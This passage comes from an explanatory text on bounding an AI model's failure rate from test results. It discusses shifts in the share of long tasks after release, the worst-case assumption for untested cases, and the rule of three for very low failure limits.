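| A customer who sends half long tasks | 130 |
| Long tasks only | 258 |

If the operator can accept 10 failures in 100,000 requests, the claim that the failure rate is within this limit holds whether long tasks make up 1% or 2% of requests. It stops holding when their share reaches about 3.5%. It doesn't hold for the customer whose requests are half long tasks, and that customer needs to know this.

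The operator should therefore track the share of long tasks after release. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) notes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact mix of use before a product is on the market. After release, shares are much easier to measure than failure rates, because software can count long tasks without anyone judging whether they succeeded. New kinds of request are harder to count, but the operator can check a random sample of requests for any that don't fit the existing categories.

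*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes updating the upper bound whenever the shares change and running more tests to bring it back down. This can take a lot of testing. If the share of long tasks doubled to 2%, the assistant's bound would rise from 3.6 to 6.1 in 100,000. Lowering it to 3.6 again would take about 42,000 long tasks in total, if they kept failing at a rate of 1 in 1,000. A larger test before release would have left more room for such a change.

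### Whether assuming the worst is too strict

Setting u_out to 1 bounds the failure rate using only what the test has ruled out. This is useful even though every system has some untested cases and nobody believes that they all fail. For example, a test of the assistant without long tasks hasn't ruled out a failure rate of 1 in 100. That bound is a terrible forecast of the assistant's failure rate, so an operator who wants to know how many failures to expect next month should use a best estimate for long tasks, even if it comes from a similar product.

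Assuming that every omitted case fails raises the bound on the overall failure rate only slightly when those cases are rare. If evaluators leave out a kind of request that makes up 1 in a million of the total, the bound rises by at most 1 in a million. For larger shares, 30 tests of the omitted cases without a failure reduce u_out, the upper bound on their failure rate, from 1 to about 1 in 10, and prior evidence can reduce it further. The assumption makes a claim useless only when the omitted cases are common and nobody has any evidence about them, and such a claim has little support even without the assumption.

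The objection is stronger when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. To support a limit of 1 in a billion by this method, the operator would have to show that unfamiliar kinds of request make up less than 1 in a billion of all requests. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion logged requests with no unfamiliar ones, or 25 years of the assistant's traffic. Claims about rates this low need evidence from the system's design, such as a simple safeguard that engineers can verify completely.
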